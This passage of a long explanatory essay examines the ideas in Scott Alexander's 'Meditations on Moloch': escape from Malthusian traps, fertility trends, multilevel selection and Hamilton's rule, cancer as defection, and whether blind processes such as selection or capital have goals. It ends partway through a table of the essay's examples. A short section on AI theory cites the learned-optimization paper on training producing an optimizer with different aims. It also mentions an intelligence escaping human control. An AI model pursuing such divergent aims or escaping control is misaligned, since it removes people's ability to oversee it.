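Suppose that in the worked example births fall below deaths whenever income is above 3. Doubling A from 1 to 2 raises income to 2, and population growth brings it back to 1 as before. But if A suddenly quadruples, income jumps to 4 and the population starts to shrink, which raises income further. This happens without anyone agreeing to have fewer children for the good of the others. Nintil similarly argues that people historically escaped the trap as a side effect of rapid innovation, not by recognising it and agreeing on a way out.

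*Escaping Malthus*, a study of 2.3 million women in developing countries, found that they had more children in good economic years, as in a Malthusian economy, but fewer as their countries grew richer over the long run. A rise in births during a boom is therefore weak evidence that a country is still in the trap.

Worldwide, fertility has fallen from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration, or somewhat more where many children die. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists United Nations estimates for the 20 largest economies, which go as low as 0.76. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above 2.1. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde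 and Patrick Norrick calculate that the world is already below replacement and that its population will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations expects.

### Whether inherited fertility could reverse the decline

Selection might eventually raise fertility again. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) argue that people from large families tend to have more children, partly for genetic reasons, and make up a growing share of the population. Among Danes born in 1968–69, the 8.8% with at least four siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's children up to 1994.

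Collins and Page's model compares the number of children the average adult has with the number in the average child's family. The second number is larger, because large families contain more children and childless adults contribute none. Under the distribution of family sizes they assume, it is larger by exactly one, so if adults have 1.5 children on average, the average child comes from a family of 2.5 children. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation. They project a world fertility rate of 2.21 at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 if they leave inheritance out.

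The increase of 0.3 is the same whether fertility is high or low, so the model implies that fertility always rises once a country has completed the transition. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that fertility has not done so in developed countries over the past half century. They also show that a population can shrink even if one group has many children and usually passes on its high fertility. In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, but only 80% of the daughters stay in the group, which leaves 0.96 successors for each woman. Women in the other group have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility, which is not enough to make up the loss. In the long run, the whole population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

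High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility had fallen in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. In the United States, fertility was about 20% lower among women born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1940s, for both religious and non-religious women.

The earlier paper *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a lasting recovery to above replacement. Current figures show no such recovery, though 14 years is only about half a generation. In a comment on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, a researcher who co-wrote the later paper described inheritance as a force acting against the decline and accepted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would get back above replacement.

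Even a return to population growth would not necessarily bring back the trap. At 2.21 children per woman, each generation would be about 5% larger than the last. Technology would have to improve by only about 0.2% a year to keep income per head from falling, by the formula in the worked example. If fertility kept rising by 0.3 children per woman each generation, it would reach 4 after about six more generations, and technology would then have to improve by more than 2% a year.

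## Checking whether selection among groups protects cooperation

In the earlier model of animals that cooperate or defect by instinct, defectors took over because every animal was equally likely to meet every other. But most animals and people deal mainly with members of their own group, and some groups do better than others. Selection then acts both among individuals within a group and among groups, which biologists call multilevel selection. It can make cooperators more common in the whole population even while their share of every group falls.

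### How cooperators can lose in both groups and gain overall

Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Cooperators help everyone in their own group, so a defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the group's share of cooperators. Helping leaves a cooperator with 0.2 fewer offspring than a defector in the same group.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
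|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 192 of 244 (79%) | 24 of 136 (18%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Defectors do better than cooperators in each group, but most defectors live in the group where everyone does badly.

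If the two groups stay separate, the gain doesn't last:

| Generation | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 18% | 57% |
| 5 | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 63% | 4% | 63% |
| 20 | 38% | under 1% | 38% |
| 30 | 13% | under 1% | 13% |

The overall share rises while the first group is outgrowing the second. By the fifth generation, the first group makes up 96% of all the animals, so further growth relative to the second group can barely raise the overall share, which then falls as the share inside the first group declines.

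Cooperators can keep gaining if the animals regularly form new groups that differ in their share of cooperators. Suppose the first generation's offspring, 57% of them cooperators, form two new groups of equal size. The overall share of cooperators rises to 63% in the next generation if the groups have 87% and 27% cooperators, but falls to 54% if both have 57%. Competition among groups can also continue if successful groups split and their daughter groups replace failed ones, since small daughter groups will differ by chance.

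### The two-level Price equation and Hamilton's rule

The Price equation, which measures how strongly a trait goes together with having more offspring, also has a two-level form. For groups of equal size, it is:

average offspring × change in the share of cooperators = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

The first covariance is between each group's share of cooperators and its average number of offspring. In the example, the groups average 2.44 and 1.36 offspring, so this covariance is +0.162. The second is between being a cooperator and number of offspring within a group, and it is −0.032 in both groups. The total is 0.13. Dividing it by the overall average of 1.9 offspring gives a rise of 0.068 in the share of cooperators, from 50% to 57%.

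Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the same answer in another way. Helping spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2 and for cousins it is 1/8, which is why the biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

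More generally, r measures assortment, or how much more often cooperators meet cooperators than defectors meet cooperators. In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in one with 32%, so r is 0.36. Each cooperator gives up 0.2 to produce a total benefit of 2, and 0.36 × 2 is 0.72, well above 0.2. The break-even value of r is 0.1, which groups with 66 and 34 cooperators would just exceed but groups with 65 and 35 would not.

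Random grouping is therefore not enough to protect cooperation. In random groups of n members, r is about 1/n, or 0.01 in groups of 100. It exceeds 0.1 only in groups of fewer than ten, where each cooperator gets back more than 0.2 from its own help, so cooperating is no sacrifice.

Cooperation can also survive among non-relatives if cooperators have another way to find each other. Customers who leave dishonest shops and partners who check each other's records both raise r. In a simple model where cooperators help anyone who isn't a known cheat, defectors cannot invade if the chance of knowing someone's reputation is greater than c/b. If the recipient gains three times what the helper gives up, people need to know the reputations of more than a third of those they meet.

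### Groups that split and neighbours who copy

In a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, a group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group, chosen at random, dies out to make room. Cooperation is favoured if

b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q

where n is the maximum group size, m is the number of groups, λ is the chance that a newborn moves to another group, and q is the chance that a full group splits. With 200 groups of up to 20 members and no migration, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the cost. With 20 groups of up to 200, it has to be 11 times the cost. If migration is ten times as likely as splitting, the required ratio rises by another 10. The formula assumes that helping has only a small effect on reproduction and that groups rarely split or exchange members.

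Cooperators can also benefit from a network of neighbours without any separate groups. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied populations in which each individual has k neighbours, and a cooperator pays c for each neighbour to receive b. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the gap. Cooperation is favoured if

b/c > k

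This is because cooperators form clusters, so a cooperator competing for the empty place has, on average, one more cooperative neighbour than a competing defector. It gains an extra b from that neighbour but loses ck by helping its own k neighbours. With four neighbours, it has the advantage only if b is more than four times c.

The rule depends on how individuals are replaced. If individuals stay alive but sometimes copy a successful neighbour, the threshold rises to k + 2, or six in this example. Firms that copy each other are closest to this case, so the simple rule would make cooperation among them look easier than it is. If an individual reproduces and its offspring then displaces a random neighbour, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation.

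Real networks also have strong and weak links. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an effective number of neighbours, which can be small for someone who has many acquaintances but deals mostly with a few. The fish-farm lake also differs from these networks in that each farm's waste affects a thousand farms at once. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) found that networks can also promote cooperation in many games with more than two players, but that doesn't help if everyone is everyone else's neighbour, as on the lake.

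### Flour beetles and caged hens

The biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles in the 1970s. Every 37 days he started new colonies, taking the founders from the largest colonies in one treatment and from the smallest in another. In a control without group selection, the average colony shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Group selection changed colony size within three or four rounds, and at times the selected colonies differed in size from the controls by more than 200%.

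Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported an experiment with laying hens, which often peck each other to death in shared cages. Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family for breeding. The results changed quickly:

| | At first | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying in a year | 68% (second generation) | 8.8% |
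| Average survival in a year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the end, the hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone, whose mortality was 9.1%. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

ProSocial World (2016) describes a parallel experiment in which breeding from the most productive hen in each cage produced a strain of bullies, because the top hen laid well by suppressing the others. Muir's own paper used an unselected line as the control, so its figures measure the effect of group selection but not the damage done by individual selection. Muir had seen such damage in beetles, though. He told the biologist David Sloan Wilson in an interview that when he selected beetles for survival on little food, they evolved to mature early and eat those that matured more slowly.

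Muir's hens had two advantages that wild animals often lack. Each cage held relatives, which made r high, and no hen could move to another cage. Muir told Wilson that group selection works poorly when groups are formed at random. A pig-breeding company also got rapid improvements with the method, but new owners abandoned the line because its peaceful pigs, which did well among themselves, were beaten up when mixed with ordinary ones.

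Evidence outside breeding programmes is harder to interpret. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies supporting multilevel selection, 100 of them in the field. They counted a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if individual selection was stronger, as it was in some. They left out 166 empirical papers that offered group selection only as a possible explanation. The total therefore shows that biologists can measure group effects in many species, but not how often those effects are strong enough to protect cooperation. In the 25 studies that compared the levels by regression, selection was about equally strong on individuals and on groups.

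### Cancer and the body's defences

An animal's body is a group of cells, and cancer cells defect by multiplying at the expense of the rest. Wade says in Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) that cancer biologists have for decades described tumours as a multilevel selection process.

Alexander's account of cancer stops when the body dies. But bodies also compete, and those that suppress tumours for long enough to reproduce leave more offspring. This selection has given animals strong defences against cancer. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, any of which might seem able to start a tumour, yet cancer causes only about one death in six worldwide.

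The most basic defence is that each body grows from a single fertilised egg. Its cells begin with the same genes, so r is close to 1 and Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c. A mutation in a lung cell can start a tumour, but the person's children don't inherit it. Each generation therefore starts with almost perfect cooperation, unlike the two groups of 100.

Other defences work during life. Most cells lining the gut die within days, so a mutant among them has little time to spread. The immune system destroys some abnormal cells, and a gene called TP53 causes many damaged cells to self-destruct. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that elephants have at least 20 copies of this gene, whereas humans have one. They estimated that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people, although an elephant has far more cells that could become cancerous.

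These defences weaken with age. A tumour that kills someone at 80 hardly affects how many children they have, so selection among bodies does little to prevent it.

They also fail when a tumour can spread to another body before its host dies. Tasmanian devils bite each other's faces, and since the 1990s a tumour spread by these bites has killed most of the wild population. A contagious tumour in dogs has survived for thousands of years. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, this is migration undoing the effect of group death. An executive who strips a company of its assets and moves to another before it collapses escapes group selection in the same way.

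### Whether human groups die out fast enough

Human groups differ in customs as well as genes. Migration quickly makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, but newcomers often adopt local customs, so the groups can stay culturally different. If groups with more cooperative customs last longer, those customs can spread. Anthropologists call this cultural group selection.

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast selection among groups could work. Depending on the region, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups died out each generation. Many members of a defeated group survived and joined other groups, which was enough to end the old group and its customs.

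Suppose only groups without a useful custom die out, and groups with the custom always replace them. If 10% of groups die out in each generation, the custom takes about 21 generations, or roughly 500 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. At an extinction rate of 1.6% per generation it takes about 3,400 years, and at 31.3% about 150 years. In reality, groups with the custom also die out, which slows its spread. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single beneficial custom would typically need 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

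Selection among groups is fast enough to have shaped human societies over thousands of years, but much too slow to correct a problem that a new technology creates within a decade. Groups can learn faster by copying successful neighbours, but they must first recognise what made those neighbours successful.

Muir argues that competition between companies works like his selection of hens, because companies whose members don't cooperate go out of business. The studies of manufacturers only weakly support this. Even large differences in productivity had little effect on which firms grew, so a company full of internal rivalry may survive for a long time.

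### The dispute over group selection

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't exhaust its food. Such restraint would save the rats on Alexander's island. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Williams objected that an animal breeding freely among restrained ones would leave more descendants. Maynard Smith's models suggested that group selection could overcome this advantage only under restrictive conditions, such as small groups with little migration between them. Williams argued that selection among individuals could explain most supposed group adaptations more simply.

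Lecture notes from the University of Utah give two general reasons to doubt that selection among groups protects cooperation. Migration makes groups differ less than individuals do, and groups often last for many generations, so selection among them is slow. But according to the same notes, group selection in flour beetles was stronger than models predicted. Muir's explanation for similar results in hens is that the models left out each animal's effect on its companions. In a pen of 16 pigs, each pig affects 15 others, so breeding for less harmful behaviour can achieve more than breeding for individual growth.

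Starting in the 1970s, Wilson and others revived group selection in a two-level form, which accepts that defectors win inside groups. Stuart West and other defenders of kin selection replied that Hamilton's rule already covered these cases. In *Group selection and kin selection* (2007), Lehmann, Keller, West and colleagues derived Traulsen and Nowak's result exactly from kin selection. Because groups in that model rarely split or exchange members, everyone in a group descends from one ancestor by the time it splits, so relatedness (r) is 1. Lehmann and colleagues wrote that calling this a different mechanism "will only bring confusion".

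For the two groups of 100, the Price equation gives 0.162 − 0.032 = 0.13. Hamilton's rule gives 0.25 × (0.36 × 2 − 0.2), which is also 0.13, where 0.25 is the variance of the trait when half the animals cooperate. Both methods predict the same change, so counting cooperators cannot show that one is right and the other wrong.

The equivalence doesn't show what causes the change. Suppose animals never interact, but those with good eyesight have two offspring each and the rest have one. A group in which 80% have good eyesight will outgrow one in which 20% do, and the Price equation will show a positive effect between groups, even though group membership doesn't affect how many offspring any animal has. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) explains that the equation's terms do not by themselves identify the level at which selection acts. A better test is whether the same kind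 of animal does better in a more cooperative group. In the cooperation example it does, since a defector has 2.6 offspring in the first group and 1.4 in the second.

Thinking in terms of kin selection, rather than counting groups, also makes it easier to see that relatives who stay together both help each other and compete for the same food and space. Lehmann and colleagues note that in some models where each generation dies before the next one breeds, this competition completely cancels the benefit of helping. Something similar may happen between groups. According to *The cancellation effect at the group level*, existing models assume that every group competes equally with all the others. If cooperative groups instead compete mostly with cooperative neighbours, they lose much of their advantage.

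### Slack as shelter from competition

Alexander returned to competition between groups in his 2020 essay "Studies on Slack". Slack is freedom from immediate pressure, which can come from spare food, time or money. He imagines eyeless animals that could evolve eyes only through several steps, none of which helps until all are complete. On a crowded mainland, animals with partial eyes lose to animals that don't waste energy on them. On sheltered islands, animals with partial eyes can survive long enough for the remaining steps to occur, and their sighted descendants can then take over the mainland.

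Suppose half an eye reduces an animal's offspring by 5% on the mainland but by only 0.5% on an island with plenty of food. After 50 generations, the ratio of half-eyed animals to others has fallen by 92% on the mainland and by 22% on the island. The next mutation can therefore occur in many more half-eyed animals on the island.

Slack protects useless traits as well as promising ones. Alexander's solution is to combine shelter inside a group with competition outside it. A company can pay its researchers for years without a profit, as long as it eventually has to sell something. Similarly, the body feeds its healthy cells without making them fight for food, but the body itself has to survive. A monopoly can be just as generous to its staff, but without serious rivals it has no outside test of whether the generosity is producing anything.

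### Where groups are hostile or there is only one

Selection among groups favours whatever helps a group win, and that may be better cooperation in war. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2025) models pairwise conflicts between groups, in which each group's mix of cooperators and defectors affects which one wins. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated early human groups and found that altruism towards one's own group and hostility to outsiders could evolve together, although neither would have survived alone. A country whose soldiers will die for each other has solved a collective action problem at home, but its neighbours may have to arm themselves as a result.

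Groups also need to be separate enough that one can fail without the others failing. If there were ten lakes of fish farms, owners from a lake where everyone ran a filter could buy the bankrupt farms on a lake where nobody did, and bring their rules with them. Alexander's farms all share one lake, so there are no owners from a cleaner lake to take over. With only one group, the term for selection between groups in the two-level Price equation is zero, which leaves only selection within the group, where cooperation loses.

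The same is true of harm that affects the whole world. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the full cost, but its rivals share the benefit. A cooler climate gives it no advantage over them, even if cuts by all countries would leave every country better off.

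## Judging whether a blind process has goals

It is hard to describe selection without making it sound like somebody's plan. Biologists write that tumours evade the immune system, and in Alexander's essay Moloch offers people a bargain. Such language can mean any of three things, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. The process has a direction. A river runs downhill, and among animals playing the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma the share of defectors rises every generation.
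2. It optimizes something. It reaches a narrow range of end states from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance, as a tree does when it regrows a lost branch.
3. It is an agent with goals. It represents an outcome in some way and picks actions that lead there, as a chess player does.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

A cactus has no brain, but a biologist can make sense of its spines by supposing that it wants to survive and grows them to keep animals from eating it. Philosophers of biology call this agential thinking. Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes two uses of it, according to Robert Wilson's review. Okasha thinks that treating an evolved organism as an agent is often justified, but that treating natural selection itself as an agent in search of fitter designs often leads to confusion.

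Okasha argues that even an organism must have "unity of purpose" to count as an agent, meaning that its traits must have evolved because they serve one overall goal, the organism's own fitness. Some flowering plants partly fail this condition because they carry mitochondrial genes that stop them making pollen. Mitochondria usually reach the next generation through seeds and not pollen, so these genes can spread even though the plant has lost one of its ways to reproduce. Stopping pollen production makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Robert Wilson objects that people also have internal conflicts and still count as agents. If unity comes in degrees, it is less useful for deciding what to call an agent.

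Daniel Dennett set a looser standard. In his intentional stance, you assume that a thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The description is legitimate if the predictions are good and you couldn't easily get them another way. A chess computer qualifies because its next move is much easier to predict from the aim of winning than from the currents in its chips. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't meet the standard, because you could already predict that it would stay there.

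The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who see agendas everywhere of "Darwinian paranoia". In *Agential thinking*, Walter Veit reports Dennett's reply that the phrase was brilliant propaganda against a useful habit. Veit argues that the habit has dangers that philosophers have seldom examined. Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, defends it as a way of finding hypotheses, because people are much better at logical problems about agents with goals than at the same problems in the abstract. That is a good reason to use agential thinking to come up with a model, but it isn't evidence that the thing being modelled has goals.

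### What Fisher's theorem leaves out

If selection always made a population fitter, there would be some reason to say that it aims at fitness. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) can look like a proof that it does. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness apparently cannot fall.

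But average fitness does fall in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. In 1972 George Price explained that Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. It covers the part caused by selection changing the mix of genes while everything else stays fixed, including how each animal's companions affect it.

The calculation for the population that starts with 90% cooperators shows both parts. Cooperators average 2.7 offspring, defectors 4.6 and the whole population 2.89. After one generation, 84% are cooperators. If each type still had its old number of offspring, the average would now be 3.002, a rise of 0.112. This rise equals the variance in fitness, 0.325, divided by the old average, 2.89, which is the form the theorem takes when generations are separate. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, so cooperators average only 2.52 offspring and defectors 4.36. This lowers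 the average by 0.187, to 2.815.

The same thing happens every generation until the average is close to 1, the lowest that any mix of the two types can produce. Selection does raise average fitness when the animals don't affect each other. If half of them have good eyesight and leave two offspring each, while the rest leave one, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.67 in one generation and eventually reaches 2.

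Okasha concludes that no theory guarantees that selection maximizes fitness, and that biologists must show case by case that a trait is well adapted. You can describe any process that reaches an end state as maximizing something, by naming that state as the thing maximized. Selection among the animals maximizes the share of defectors in this weak sense.

### Potential games

When players choose their actions, there is sometimes a less arbitrary answer. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that in some games a single function, which they called a potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy and the others don't, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

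To find it for the standard prisoner's dilemma, start by setting it to 0 at mutual defection. A lone cooperator gains 1 by switching to defection, so the potential must be −1 when one player cooperates. A player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2, so it must be −3 there:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −3 | −1 |
| Row defects | −1 | 0 |

Every selfish move raises the number, which is highest at mutual defection. The post *Moloch games* proposes to treat this function as what the group's dynamics "want", as opposed to what its members want. (The post's own table has −3 for mutual cooperation where its payoffs imply −2, but this doesn't affect the proposal.)

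On the fish-farm lake, an owner who switches off a filter gains $299 whatever the others do, so the potential is 299 times the number of filters that are off. As the owners switch off their filters, the potential climbs from 0 to 299,000 while the lake's total profit falls from $700,000 to zero. The owners want money, and none of them has any reason to care about the potential or calculate it, but an outsider who saw only the filters might well conclude that something on the lake wanted them off.

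The stag hunt shows why a potential is not the goal of some larger agent. If a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, the potential is 0 when both hunt hares, −3 when they split up and −2 when both hunt stag. An agent that controlled both hunters and wanted a high potential would move them from stag to hares. But two hunters who trust each other stay with the stag, because either would lose 1 by switching to hares alone. A commenter on *Moloch games* noted that the phrase "controls all players simultaneously" would wrongly suggest that the players jump directly to the highest potential.

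Another commenter objected that a potential can exist even when nobody has anything to complain about. For example, the two shops that both prefer to open on Sundays have a potential, and it peaks at the outcome they like better. The post's author accepted this but replied that you have to know what a society is moving towards before you can ask whether its members would want it. A third commenter saw no benefit in positing another agent besides the existing ones. Monderer and Shapley had asked what the firms in one of their examples were jointly trying to maximize, and said they did not have an answer.

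Some games have no potential function. In rock-paper-scissors, players can take turns switching to a better move until they are back where they started, so no function could rise at every step. Selection can also cycle, without reaching an end state that could be mistaken for its purpose. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described three types of male side-blotched lizard in California. Aggressive males with large territories displace males that guard a mate, guarding males keep out males that sneak in, and sneaking males succeed against the aggressive males, who have too much territory to watch. Each type becomes common in turn.

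### Two definitions of optimization from AI theory

AI researchers need to know when a system is optimizing, because a machine that reliably steers towards some outcome may be difficult to stop. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines an optimizing system by its behaviour. Such a system moves from a broad set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so even if disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The universe as a whole tends towards disorder, but it barely qualifies. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, so the set of target states is hardly smaller than the set of starting states.

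The animals in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma are an optimizing system in this sense. Any population that starts with some defectors ends up almost entirely defectors. If a keeper restocked the population until 48% were cooperators, their share would fall below 1% again within four generations.

Flint also considers how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot push the ball uphill, but no change that small will make the valley do it. By this measure the lake resembles the robot, because the filter owners respond to changes in their costs. With a $400 fine, an owner who switches off a filter loses $101 instead of gaining $299, so the potential now peaks when every filter is running.

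"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer by its internal workings. Such a system searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. Many things are optimized without being optimizers. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in because its designer, not the cap itself, searched for a good shape.

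| System | Returns to a narrow target | Searches using its own objective |
|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls | No | No |
| Tree | Yes | No |
| Cooperating and defecting animals | Yes | No |
| Fish-farm lake | Yes | Each owner does, the lake does not |
| Robot planning how to move a ball | Yes | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution, which produced people who want things other than descendants, as an analogy for a training process that produces an optimizer with different aims. But their definition of an optimizer, strictly applied, excludes natural selection, which tries out variants but has no stored objective to score them against.

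### Land's capital and Alexander's reply

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism has a purpose that isn't ours. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he contrasts it with a thermostat, which corrects every departure from a set temperature. Under capitalism, commerce pays for industry and industry gives commerce more to sell, so each round makes the next one larger. In Land's account, this circuit has no aim outside itself, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". In *Teleoplexy*, he adds that capital grows by diverting resources from consumption into better means of production, as when a fisherman goes hungry for a week to make a net.

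*The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Land, 2014) points out that people who study markets and people who build intelligent machines keep arriving at the same vocabulary of self-organization and spontaneous order, and suggests that the two are converging on one thing. Land answers the objection that capital is only a tool for human ends by arguing that every end began as a tool. For example, animals came to want food and sex because wanting them helped genes to spread.

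Part of this can be explained without a mysterious intelligence. Suppose half of all capital belongs to people who reinvest their whole return and the other half to people who spend part of theirs. The first group's share grows, just as the ruthless firms' share of their market did, so most capital ends up belonging to people who use it to make more capital, whatever anyone wanted it for.

Alexander accepts much of Land's description but disagrees with his conclusion. Land calls the forces that punish impractical societies "Gnon", from "Nature or Nature's God", and thinks people should conform to them. Alexander replies that obedience might gain people a little time but would bring no reward. Evolution has no moral sense, and it produced wasps that lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the young eat from the inside. Obeying such a process will not protect people from it.

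Alexander also says that Land missed the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If this is true, an intelligence that escaped human control might care about nothing worthwhile and might not even be conscious. Land rejects the thesis. He thinks a mind capable of improving itself would also examine its values and come to value intelligence for its own sake. Alexander wants his Gardener to remove the process from power.

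### Does capital reach the same end, recover and plan ahead?

The first test is whether different starting points lead to the same end. The Soviet Union abolished most private capital, but Russia returned to markets in the 1990s, as China had begun to do in 1978. Song China, however, had large markets, paper money and, by the historian Robert Hartwell's estimate, an iron industry producing about 125,000 tons a year in 1078, and no runaway growth followed. If some range of starting points leads to industrial capitalism, a rich commercial society can remain outside that range for centuries.

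Recovery from disturbance is the best evidence for Land's view. American income per head fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, but later returned to the path of roughly 2% annual growth it had followed since about 1870. Land's own account of a runaway circuit doesn't explain this recovery well. Such a circuit amplifies disturbances in both directions, so when banks fail and firms cut back, more banks fail. Reversing the decline takes an opposing force, and in the 1930s much of that force came from governments. The growth rate has also been too steady over this long period to fit well with a circuit whose feedback keeps strengthening.

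Land could reply that the target is more capital, with no upper limit. *The ground of optimization* allows for targets like this, giving the example of a person trying to get rich who overcomes many kinds of obstacles but never reaches a final bank balance. But that person can foresee trouble and plan for it, which leads to the third test.

Selection fails the test for having goals, even when its results look planned. In 2016, Michael Baym and colleagues at Harvard let bacteria spread across a giant dish with bands of increasingly strong antibiotic. In less than two weeks, some could live in a dose a thousand times stronger than the one that stopped their ancestors. The bacteria could not adapt directly to the strongest dose and had to evolve in the weaker bands first. A planner would have let the highly resistant mutants through, but some of them never led the advance because less resistant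 bacteria in front of them had taken the space.

Capital at first looks like a better candidate for having goals, since firms hire people to forecast and prepare. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such systems as nested levels of optimization, with markets or evolution as the outer check on the inner levels. The foresight is at the inner level, within firms. In July 2007 the head of Citigroup said that his bank had to keep dancing while the music played. He could see that the music might stop, but no bank could protect the system by pulling back alone.

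Okasha's condition also counts against treating capital as an agent. 421's *Nick Land* quotes Land's description of capital as "essentially capitals, at war". If so, a single firm, with one budget and one board, is a much better candidate for an agent than capital as a whole. Rival firms would still be working against each other if machines did their planning. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a critical study of Land, grants that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but finds good reason to doubt that capital has broken away from human subjectivity.

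Alexander's picture has a related problem, because he calls competition blind and idiotic but says in the same sentence that it fully intends to leave people nothing. He means the intention as mythology. His argument against compromise depends only on competition being blind and idiotic, since that means there is nobody to make a deal with.

### What calling it an agent hides

Threats, promises and offers of a share can influence an agent, but they have no effect on a blind process such as the growth of a tumour. Fish-farm owners can agree to run their filters if the others do, and a fine influences them before anyone has paid it. A ruler who wanted the whole galaxy might settle for most of it and leave a corner for art. But a patient's need to breathe does not stop cancer cells from invading the lungs.

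The opposite error is to expect a blind process to resist reform as an opponent would. If the lake gets its $400 fine, any effort to repeal it will come from people, perhaps some of the owners. They can be identified, they have budgets, and others can answer their arguments.

Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, claims more modestly that Moloch could be a force in the way gravity is, since an equation also describes the decline of cooperation. He is replying to Richard Ngo, who compares failures to coordinate to missing technology. In Ngo's comparison, we lack flying cars because people haven't built them, not because a force is holding them back. Wilberg is right that selection pushes the population in some direction, but that direction depends on the payoffs and on who meets whom, and people can sometimes change both.

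A blind process can also have weaknesses that a planner would not. Cancer drugs often kill the sensitive cells and leave the resistant ones without competition. In a small trial for advanced prostate cancer, Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues stopped the drug once a blood marker had halved, and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. During the breaks, sensitive cells grew back and competed with the resistant ones. The median time before the cancer progressed was 33.5 months, compared with 14.3 months for similar patients on continuous treatment. The groups had only 17 and 16 patients, who were not randomly assigned, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The treatment relies on the sensitive cells multiplying whenever they can, even though that keeps the tumour treatable.

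## Sorting the essay's fourteen examples

The table shows the results of applying the diagnostic questions to Alexander's list. "Variants" are the competing firms, cells, customs or officeholders, and confidence applies to the whole row.

| Example | Who chooses | Payoffs | Does rank matter? | Does population growth matter? | Do some variants replace others? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
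| 1. Prisoner's dilemma | Both players | Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | No | High |
| 2. Dollar auction | Bidders | Contest | Yes | No | No | High |
| 3. Fish farms | Owners | Prisoner's dilemma with many players | No | No | Not necessarily | High |
| 4. Rats | Nobody | No choice to make | No | Yes | Yes | High |
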